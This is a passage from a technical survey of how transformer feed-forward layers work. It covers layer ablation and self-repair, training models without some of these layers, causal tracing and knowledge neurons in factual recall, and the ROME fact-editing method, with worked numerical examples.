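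The fourth stage has the weakest support. When Lad and colleagues ran groups of five consecutive blocks from the second half of the model twice, the final prediction became more confident. This is evidence that whole blocks sharpen the prediction, but confidence neurons in the last feed-forward layers often make the model less sure. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls the stage "residual calibration", a name that allows for changes in both directions.

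Deleting layers also can't show where the second stage ends and the third begins, because models tolerate deletions throughout the middle layers. The evidence for that boundary comes from the probes, vocabulary projections and neuron counts. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and say that one layer can take part in several stages. This fits the Dallas example in Llama 3.1, where neurons for the idea of a capital appeared from block 3 to block 20.

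### Why small damage doesn't mean an idle layer

An average over a million tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them. If a layer matters for only one token in 100, and deleting it adds 3 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, and each extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.) The French neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model behaved much like this.

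Later layers can also make up for a removed layer, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. Suppose an attention layer normally adds 4 to the score of "Rome", and after its removal a later layer adds 3 more than usual. The score falls by only 1, so an experimenter who looks only at the final score would conclude that the removed layer contributes very little.

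McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. Ablating one layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the compensation seems to come from particular layers rather than from a general readjustment of the whole network.

This compensation was between attention layers, but McGrath and colleagues found a related effect in late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the score of the highest-scoring token. If an ablation weakens that token, these layers lower its score less, which offsets part of the damage without requiring any mechanism to detect the missing component.

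In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found evidence for this mechanism when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. A small number of feed-forward neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution did so less once the head was removed. The final normalisation also contributed to the repair, because removing a component often shortens the residual stream vector and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

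These results make a small effect from deleting a single layer hard to interpret, but they don't show that every layer that seems unimportant has a hidden function. To establish that a particular layer has one, an experimenter would need to measure its direct contribution or delete it together with the layers that might compensate for it.

### Removing parts of every feed-forward layer at once

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared removing parts of the feed-forward layers one at a time with removing them together, in a 12-block model with 125 million parameters. In each of this model's feed-forward layers, 768 of the 3,072 hidden units are "logic units", which compute a soft version of "A and B" or "A and not B" from two values between 0 and 1. The rest are standard neurons. The model's perplexity was almost the same as that of a standard model of equal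 size.

Oskin set the outputs of the logic units to zero, first in one layer at a time and then in all twelve at once, and measured the loss on a fixed batch of 131,000 tokens.

| Units removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Logic units in layer 0 (counting from 0) | 2.23 |
| Logic units in each layer separately, increases added up | about 3.5 |
| Logic units in all layers together | 5.16 |
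| The same number of random standard neurons in all layers together | 4.63 |

Removing the logic units of every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, about 1.7 more than the sum of the separate removals. That multiplies perplexity by about 174, whereas the sum, 3.5 nats, would multiply it by about 33. Removing the logic units of any one of the eleven later layers raised perplexity by only 1 to 6 points, from about 20, so an experimenter who tested these layers only separately might have called them all dispensable.

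Oskin concludes that the logic units in different layers form a redundant pathway. That may be right, but the numbers would also fit layers that don't duplicate or compensate for one another. Suppose the correct next token is "milk", which would trail "tea" by 2 points without two of the layers, and each of those layers independently adds 4 points to "milk". Removing either layer would leave "milk" ahead by 2 points, but removing both would put "tea" ahead.

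- With both layers, "milk" leads by 6 and the loss is 0.002 nats.
- With either layer alone, "milk" leads by 2 and the loss is 0.127 nats.
- With neither, "tea" leads by 2 and the loss is 2.127 nats.

Removing the layers one at a time raises the loss by about 0.25 nats in total, while removing them together raises it by 2.12, even though each layer's contribution is the same in every case. This is because, when a model is already confident in the correct token, the loss rises little as that token's lead over the alternatives shrinks, but a lot when the lead disappears. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects therefore shows that single removals underestimate what the layers do together, but it doesn't show why.

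In the random control, removing standard neurons did nearly as much damage as removing logic units, so most of the 5.16 nats comes from losing a large part of every feed-forward layer and has little to do with logic. The control didn't remove neurons from each layer separately, so we don't know whether the gap between joint and separate damage would be as large for standard neurons.

The damage from the control grew from 1.11 nats after 50,000 training steps to 4.63 at the end. The damage from removing all the logic units grew too, from 3.20 to 5.16. Oskin attributes most of this growth to co-adaptation, in which the parts of a network come to depend more on one another as they train together. Ablating a finished model partly measures this dependence.

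The first layer stands out again, this time in an experiment that removed only part of a feed-forward layer and left attention intact. Its logic units accounted for 2.23 of the roughly 3.5 nats. They were also the only units that made much use of both inputs. In later layers, the second input was nearly constant, and the units behaved more like ordinary neurons.

Even in this layer, removing single units seemed to have little effect. One unit distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words, but removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then deleted the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which removes the distinction from every unit that carries it. This did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction of the same size, so the model uses the distinction but does not depend on that particular unit. Ablating one unit at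 a time is therefore risky for the same reason as ablating one layer at a time.

### The replacement value and the number of layers

All of these deletions replaced outputs with zeros. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) checked whether replacing them with average outputs would give the same result. Kim's models split the work of a transformer between two stacks of layers. The "state" stack stores context for later tokens, and the "prediction" stack uses it to predict the next token. Each layer has attention and a feed-forward part, and the main comparison removed both together.

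The layers ranked in nearly the same order under zero and mean ablation, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. But the amount of damage differed greatly between the two methods. In a model with twelve layers in each stack, replacing the first state layer's output with zeros raised the loss by 4.59 nats, while replacing it with its average raised the loss by 8.33 nats. In an earlier design whose two streams share their weights, the increases were 3.45 nats with zeros and 0.80 with the average.

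Replacing a layer's output with its average, which adds the same non-zero vector at every position, can harm the model more than setting the output to zero. In these models, the choice between the two methods made little difference to which depths appeared to matter most. Estimates of how much a layer matters, such as "the model loses only 5%", are much less reliable.

Kim also found that removing a middle layer does little damage only when the model has many layers. With six layers in each stack, removing any state layer after the first raised the loss by at least 0.148 nats in one design and 0.236 in another. With twelve, the least damaging removal raised it by only 0.062 and 0.047 nats, respectively. Removing the attention and feed-forward parts separately showed that both contributed to the damage in the shallower models.

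Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deeper model from that of a shallower one, and found the best matches between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that a deeper model mostly does the same things in smaller steps. If so, each step would matter less, and a deletion would do less harm in a 48-block model than in a 12-block one, even if both models did the same work. They also found that skipping layers in the second half of a model had much less effect on later computation and on the output than skipping layers in the first half. They studied models that were already trained, so their results don't establish that a shallower model would have learned to perform equally well.

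### What a model can learn to do without

Deleting a feed-forward layer from a trained model shows how much that model depends on the layer, but the other layers adapted to its presence during training. Testing whether a model needs a feed-forward layer at that depth requires training one without it.

The two answers can be opposite. Kim took a trained two-stack model in which each prediction layer took its context from the state layer at the same depth, and switched all of them to the final state layer. The loss rose by 0.68 nats. Yet a model that had this arrangement from the start of training finished 0.037 nats better than the original. The change concerned attention, but the principle applies equally to feed-forward layers. (In another of Kim's trained variants, halving the width of the feed-forward layers in the state stack and widening those in the prediction stack made no clear difference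 to the loss.)

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied this approach to feed-forward layers. They trained Llama-style models from scratch with no feed-forward layers in some blocks and wider ones in the rest, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The blocks with feed-forward layers were at the start, middle or end of the model and made up between 10% and 90% of the total. Every block kept its attention layer, so the experiment isolates the effect of where feed-forward capacity is placed.

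The results are percentage changes relative to a standard model, so a rise in accuracy from 40% to 41% counts as 2.5%. Concentrating all the capacity in 10–30% of the blocks nearly always made models worse, by up to 19% in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Models with the capacity in 70–90% of the blocks often did better than the standard design.

The largest models had 1.2 billion parameters and 40 blocks. The researchers tried three placements of the feed-forward layers, each with these layers in 70% of the blocks.

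| Blocks with feed-forward layers (counting from 1) | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| First 70% (1–28) | 0.69% |
| Middle 70% (7–34) | 1.29% |
| Last 70% (13–40) | 0.52% |

The middle placement did best, but all three beat the standard model. In the deletion experiments, models collapsed when their first block was removed after training, yet a model trained with no feed-forward layers in its first twelve blocks did slightly better than one with a feed-forward layer in every block. Attention or later feed-forward layers can apparently learn during training to do whatever early feed-forward layers normally do to combine fragments into words.

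The model with the first placement had no feed-forward layers in its last twelve blocks, which include the depth where prediction neurons are normally most common. It must either have developed such neurons in earlier blocks or made its predictions in some other way. Ikeda and colleagues didn't examine the neurons of these models, so we don't know which.

The advantage of the middle placement over the other two is less certain. The placements differ by around half a percentage point on average, and results vary widely between tests. With the middle placement, perplexity improved by 6.47% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but accuracy on the reasoning test Winogrande fell by 1.83%. It would take repeated training runs to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

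The smaller models also disagreed about the best placement.

| Model | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285M parameters, 12 blocks | Last 90% (+4.72%) | Middle 90% (+4.35%) | Middle 70% (+3.78%) |
| 570M parameters, 24 blocks | Middle 70% (+1.81%) | Last 90% (+1.34%) | Middle 50% (+0.70%) |
| 570M parameters, 40 blocks | First 90% (+3.41%) | Middle 70% (+3.36%) | Middle 90% (+2.62%) |

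The middle 70% came first in only one of these three sets, although Ikeda and colleagues write that it "consistently performs best". It was the only placement in the top three every time, so it is a safe choice for a designer, but this result is weaker evidence that the middle feed-forward layers are the important ones.

To estimate each layer's importance, the researchers assumed that all the feed-forward layers missing from a model contribute equally to any change in its performance. One 40-block model without feed-forward layers in blocks 1–20 did 2.04% worse than the standard model, so each of the 20 missing layers got an importance score of 0.102 for that model. They then averaged each layer's scores over all the models that lacked it. Layers 3–10 of 12, 7–18 of 24 and 5–28 of 40 scored above average.

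The equal split is a strong assumption. If one of 20 missing layers caused all the damage, the other 19 would still get the same score. The split also favours the middle layers, whatever their function, because the models with feed-forward layers in 90% of the blocks always lack the ones at the ends. When the 12-block model improved by 4.72% without its first two feed-forward layers, each of those two received a score of about −2.4. No middle layer could receive such a score, because the middle layers were missing only from models that lacked many others, and most of those models did badly. The layers that scored above average in the 12-block model are exactly those that every 90% model had.

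The experiment also changes the width of the feed-forward layers as well as their position. The model has 28 of them instead of 40, and each has about 1.4 times as many neurons. The improvement could come from having fewer, wider layers, with their position making only a small difference. Comparing this model with one whose missing layers are spread evenly would help to separate the two explanations.

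In *One Wide Feedforward Is All You Need* (2023), Pires, Lopes and colleagues studied translation models, which have an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They trained models in which all the encoder's blocks shared one set of feed-forward weights and the decoder had no feed-forward layers. These models had far fewer parameters and were only modestly less accurate. When the researchers widened the shared layer until the model was as large as the original, it was more accurate and faster than the original.

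So separate feed-forward weights at each depth aren't essential, at least for translation. The shared layer may still do different things at different depths. Each block has its own attention, and the residual stream changes on its way through the encoder, so different neurons of the shared layer can be active in different blocks. A wide enough layer could contain neurons for word fragments that fire mostly near the input and neurons for topics that fire mostly higher up. The layer's function would then vary with depth through its activations, even though its weights stay the same.

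## Are facts stored in particular feed-forward layers?

GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the association must come from the model's weights. Many researchers believe it comes from feed-forward layers in the early and middle blocks, which add facts about the Space Needle to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Much of the evidence for this view comes from causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

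### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times.

- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves its internal activations.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model then usually fails to give the right answer.
- In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the experimenter replaces an activation at one token and depth with its clean value and lets the model continue from there.

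The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, the more the restored activation matters. Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, a gap of about 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15 (counting from 0). Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for only the attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

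These figures for separate outputs come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. The best feed-forward window, layers 13–22, covered about a fifth of the model and recovered only about a third of the gap. So even the original evidence for localisation suggests a range of layers rather than a single one.

The average is low partly because the important token varies between facts. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". When the researchers chose the best feed-forward window anywhere in the prompt for each fact, the answer's probability rose to 23.6%, close to the clean value. Choosing the best of many windows inflates this figure somewhat.

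A restored output also carries over the work of earlier layers. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this weakness of activation patching with another test. They restored the residual stream at one depth for the subject's last token, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it higher up still worked. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that recall depends on how the middle feed-forward layers process the subject's last token, though they could be preparing the name for a later lookup rather than retrieving the fact themselves.

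Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer detects the subject and adds stored properties of it, and that attention later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. They tested the proposal by editing facts in the weights of a single layer. Such edits can work, but the layers that tracing identifies are often not the best ones to edit.

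### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced factual recall from start to finish in GPT-2 XL and the 28-block GPT-J. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps. Early feed-forward layers add related information to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music". Attention then brings information about the relation, ownership, to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention extracts "Apple" from the "Beats Music" vector.

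Enrichment was measured by projecting the residual stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and finding the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

They then set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward or attention layers at that token to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing early feed-forward layers cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This ablation tests feed-forward layers separately from attention, but it doesn't distinguish retrieving facts from assembling the name. If the early layers no longer combine the fragments of "Beats Music", later layers may be unable to add information about it.

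The measure also counts related words, which aren't necessarily facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject cut the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the information about the subject does.

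In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31% for feed-forward layers. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention doesn't simply copy the most prominent attribute.

Attention may also store some of the facts, rather than only moving around facts held in feed-forward layers. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. This evidence is approximate because it relies on vocabulary projection of the weights. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) likewise argue in *Summing Up the Facts* that several independent mechanisms add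 up to produce the right answer.

### Do other models work the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. Restoring early feed-forward outputs had a large effect in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, often larger than restoring feed-forward outputs did.

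The researchers also restored the residual stream while holding selected outputs at their corrupted values. They chose the layers where the effects of restoration were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced recovery.

| Model | Attention outputs held corrupted | Feed-forward outputs held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
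| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, feed-forward layers matter most in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues give the test less weight because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They rely more on an ablation that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. In most Qwen models, removing early attention this way sharply reduced the number of relevant words among the model's predictions. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

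A simpler explanation fits both tests. Early attention brings the rest of a name to its last token, and without it the model may be unable to identify whom the prompt is about. Removing early attention would then prevent recall even if attention stored no facts. Once the researchers restored a residual stream that already contained the whole name, attention at that token would matter much less, as in the table. The difference also doesn't follow model families neatly, since Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the Qwen models in the ablation.

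Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report a replication more favourable to the original account. They studied models that start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several passes. In an ordinary model, recall might happen at a name's last token only because that is the first position with access to the whole name, but every token in a masked diffusion model can attend to the whole prompt.

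Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of similar size. Using causal tracing, they found the same site in all four, mainly in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, so Dream may have inherited this arrangement. LLaDA is the stronger replication because its developers trained it from scratch. A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, had its strongest effect at the subject's first token.

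Park and Jo also set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at the subject's last token to zero in LLaDA and Dream. The layers whose removal most lowered the answer's probability were largely those that tracing had identified, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. These correlations are less precise than they look, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers. Both methods therefore produce smooth curves, and two smooth curves with one broad peak correlate easily. Their agreement is still useful evidence, since ablation and tracing have different weaknesses.

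When Park and Jo compared facts to which the models gave similar probabilities, the diffusion models had lower peak recovery. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% of Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41–72% of Qwen 2.5's. They infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

### Knowledge neurons

The strongest version of localisation assigns facts to individual neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for neurons that help it fill in the missing word of a factual statement. They looked only at feed-forward neurons at the position of the missing word and scored each one with a method called integrated gradients:

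score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is set to w, and P′ is its rate of change. The score adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. If only one neuron changes, the integral is exactly P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when an experimenter zero-ablates that neuron. In the "tea" and "milk" example, the first neuron raises the probability of "milk" from 27% to over 99%, so its score for "milk" is about 0.72.

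A high score therefore shows that a neuron helps to produce a word in this context, but not that it stores a fact. A neuron that makes "milk" more likely in any sentence about drinks would also score highly.

Dai and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping only the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact. They reported that two to five neurons, mostly in the top layers, could account for a fact. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

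Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same kind of search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron in layer 10 for "this" and "that", which go with singular nouns, and one in layer 9 for "these" and "those", which go with plural nouns. If the method's success proves that neurons store facts, it also proves that they store grammatical number in the same way. Niu and colleagues argue that, for both facts and grammar, the neurons hold patterns of word use, which they call "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

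The grammar result alone doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, since a model could have neurons for both facts and grammar. Two other points are more damaging. Suppressing the neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word BERT chose. Also, when Niu and colleagues ran the search, they adjusted the threshold for keeping a neuron until two to five neurons remained, so the small number is partly a product of the method and can't show that a fact depends on only a few neurons.

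Balogh's experiment on GPT-2 Small is another reason for caution. Zeroing neurons selected by a similar method usually made the right answer more likely.

Niu and colleagues also point out that Dai and colleagues place facts in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues place them in the middle. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined the position where BERT produces the answer, and late neurons there often promote particular words. Meng and colleagues located facts in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has selected an answer.

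### Looking up a fact without a neuron for it

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. They studied the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They simplified the relevant part of a pretrained language model to a stack of five feed-forward layers, whose input was the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name. A linear classifier could read the sport from the stack's output with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

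Identifying an athlete's sport from their name would be hard without a non-linear layer. Suppose Ann Lee and Bob Kay play tennis, while Ann Kay and Bob Lee play golf. A linear score for tennis gives each first name and surname a fixed number of points and adds them up. The two tennis players' combined score then equals the two golfers', because both pairs contain Ann, Bob, Lee and Kay, so the tennis players cannot both score higher than both golfers. A feed-forward layer can solve the problem with a neuron that fires only when "Ann" and "Lee" occur together.

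This experiment is unusually informative about feed-forward layers because the simplified model has no attention that could supply the sport. It shows that a stack of these layers can look up facts that the input doesn't state in any simple form. But Nanda and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, to explain how the neurons do this, and they mostly failed. They suggest this is partly because a table of athletes and their sports may have no meaningful intermediate steps, unlike an algorithm for addition. Real names do allow some rules of thumb, since a name can hint at a nationality and so at a likely sport.

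A layer can also store a fact without dedicating a neuron to it. The simplest associative memory is a matrix formed by adding the outer products of each value vector with its key vector. Suppose France has the key (1, 0) and Paris, its value, is (1, 1), while Italy has the key (0.6, 0.8) and Rome, its value, is (1, −1). The combined matrix has the rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8).

- For France, the matrix returns (1.6, 0.4). The score is 2.0 for Paris and 1.2 for Rome.
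- For Italy, it returns (1.6, −0.4). The score is 1.2 for Paris and 2.0 for Rome.

Both answers are right, but neither row contains just one of the facts. The wrong answer scores 1.2 because the two keys overlap, and this interference grows as the memory stores more facts.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind once its neurons' activations are transformed. They also construct layers in which the number of stored facts grows with the number of parameters at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Storing facts in individual neurons scales worse, and a rough calculation suggests this is because a neuron has far more parameters than one fact needs. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a gated neuron has 12,288 parameters, but choosing one answer out of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits.

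The experiments used artificial facts and small transformers, so they show that this kind of storage is possible and efficient, but not that large language models use it. If they do, it would explain why a model can recall facts well even though its individual neurons are hard to interpret.

### Tracing the path to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which blocks must process a subject before the model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. In one example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

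They first looked for the earliest block after which the model could stop processing the name and still answer correctly. To test a block, they took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after it and copied them into all later blocks, which kept the name's representation fixed while the rest of the prompt ran normally. They call this locking. They tried each block in turn, starting from the embeddings, until the model answered "German", which in this example happened at block 9.

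Next, they asked which of the blocks up to that point were necessary. They ran the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English", and saved the vectors at the name. An operation called isolating then passes Merkel's vectors through only the chosen blocks, while the blocks in between receive Gates's vectors. For instance, to isolate blocks 4 and 8, they feed Merkel's embeddings straight into block 4 and the output of block 4 straight into block 8. If the answer is still "German", the model doesn't need the skipped blocks to process Merkel's name.

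A greedy search selects the blocks by taking the longest successful jump at each step. Jumping from the embeddings to block 5 failed because the model output "English". Jumping to block 4 worked, so block 4 became the first step. From there, the longest successful jump was to block 8. The search ends when it reaches block 9, or earlier if locking the current output is enough to produce the right answer.

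To look for an alternative path, the researchers repeated the search without requiring it to stop by block 9.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 blocks) | Qwen3 8B (36 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average block after which locking works (counting from 0) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the main path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one block | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
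| Average steps in the alternative path, including the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average block at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Excluding the embedding, the main path in Llama uses on average about 4.9 of the 5.6 available blocks, and two thirds of the paths skip none. In Qwen, the path uses about 7.0 of 9.0 blocks, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama.

The need for several blocks counts against the idea that one block does everything. Hochman and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge itself is distributed over many layers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because one block could store and retrieve the fact while others assemble the name or convert the fact into a form that later blocks can use. The method also patches whole blocks, so it doesn't show whether a block is necessary because of its feed-forward layer or its attention layer.

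Locking has a similar limitation, because it shows that the name needs no further processing but not that the name's vector already contains "German". The vector may only identify Merkel, and later layers at the word "is" may supply the language. In Llama 2-7B, words split into six fragments took until block 6 to assemble, so an average of 4.6 in Llama 3.1 could partly reflect the assembly of names.

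Hochman and colleagues tested whether vectors from the path explicitly represent the subject's identity by inserting them into a prompt designed to make the model write out the subject's full name. The model produced the name from at least one block on the main path for only 12.9% of the names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that recall usually doesn't need an explicit representation of the subject's identity. But failing to decode the name with one prompt is weak evidence that the vector doesn't identify the person.

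The final vector often wasn't enough. When the researchers gave it to the later blocks but used Gates's vectors in all earlier ones, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of facts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Other tokens must therefore sometimes take information from the name in earlier blocks. About 15% of paths needed this as early as block 0, which surprised the researchers because they didn't expect the model to have computed the answer by then.

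The alternative paths show that later blocks can do the necessary processing when an experimenter withholds the name from earlier ones, which resembles the self-repair that other researchers found after ablations. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses these paths in a normal run or whether they are left over from training. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the skipped blocks received a copy of Merkel's current vector instead of Gates's, their average end point moved from block 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen, while the main paths hardly changed.

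### How the roles form during training

A trained model alone doesn't show whether certain feed-forward layers specialised in facts early in training or took over that function later. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined the final version of OLMo-7B, which has 32 blocks, and 40 snapshots from its training. They used 160 facts of ten types, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*.

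For each token, they worked backwards from the output and kept the attention heads and feed-forward layers that contributed most. They called a component "general" if it contributed to more than a set share of the tokens in the sentences. Other components could specialise in names, in the answers for one type of fact, or in the answer to a single fact.

Most feed-forward layers were general from early in training. After about 150 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy had passed 80%, many of them specialised in a particular type of fact, but most of the layers that specialised later became general again. Attention heads changed far more. The share that contributed enough to have any role rose from 11% to 41%, and the heads that specialised in single facts kept changing even near the end of training.

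This suggests that feed-forward layers don't gradually come to specialise in different kinds of fact, with one layer for capitals and another for film directors. But the comparison with attention heads is uneven. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a feed-forward layer, which contains thousands of neurons, can look general even if each neuron is specialised.

They also set the threshold for feed-forward layers at 90% of tokens, compared with 10% for attention heads. A layer that contributes to 91% of all tokens counts as general. If its share falls to 89% while it still contributes to 95% of the answers about capitals, it counts as a specialist in capitals. Some apparent changes of role could therefore reflect very small changes in what a layer does. The method traces contributions without ablating layers, so it doesn't show which facts the model would lose without a given layer.

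### What a feed-forward layer does with a fact

Of the four claims one can make about a layer and a fact, the best supported is that recalling the fact depends on the layer. Restoring, freezing and zeroing feed-forward outputs all show that recall depends on early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's name, and the result holds in several model families. Most of these experiments changed several layers at once, so they support the claim for a group of layers but provide little evidence about any single layer.

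There is also good evidence that the residual stream at the subject's name encodes related information before the model answers, so later feed-forward layers have access to it, though they may not use it.

The best evidence for computation in feed-forward layers is the athlete experiment, in which five of them turned a sum of name tokens into a representation from which the sport could be read. The experiment also supports storage in these layers, since the link between an arbitrary name and a sport has to be in the weights, and the simplified model had few weights elsewhere. Both findings apply to the five layers as a group. Attention heads seem to store some associations too.

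The evidence that one particular layer, or a few of its neurons, stores a given fact is much weaker. Restoring single layers had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, and the method for finding knowledge neurons sets in advance how many it will find. Facts are localised in that recall depends mainly on one range of layers and usually on one token of the prompt. Within that range, each fact is probably spread over several layers and many neurons.

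## Does knowing where a fact is recalled show where to edit it?

If a few feed-forward layers store a fact, changing their weights should change the fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they introduced together with causal tracing, the method of restoring activations in a corrupted run. The edits worked well, and best in the middle layers, and they took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. Later experiments showed that this doesn't follow, because edits also work at layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

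### How ROME writes a fact into a matrix

The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies the neurons' activations by a matrix, W. ROME treats W as a memory that returns one output for each pattern of activations. A "key" here is the whole list of activations that an input produces, not the key vector of a single neuron. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes the output for one key while disturbing the others as little as possible:

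Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key, meaning the activations at the last token of its name, averaged over texts with different random words before the name.
- v\* is the new output. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the new answer likely, while keeping the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
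- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other inputs. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the difference between the new and old outputs, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

The two-fact memory from the previous section shows what C does. The memory's matrix has the rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and the keys are (1, 0) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for Italy. France currently returns (1.6, 0.4). Suppose we want it to return Rome, (1, −1), instead. With C computed from the two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75) and Λ is (−0.6, −1.4), so the edited matrix has the rows (1, 1.25) and (−1, 0.25). France now returns (1, −1), and Italy still returns (1.6, −0.4). Without C, Italy's output would have changed to (1.24, −1.24). A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so C can reduce such side effects but not eliminate them.

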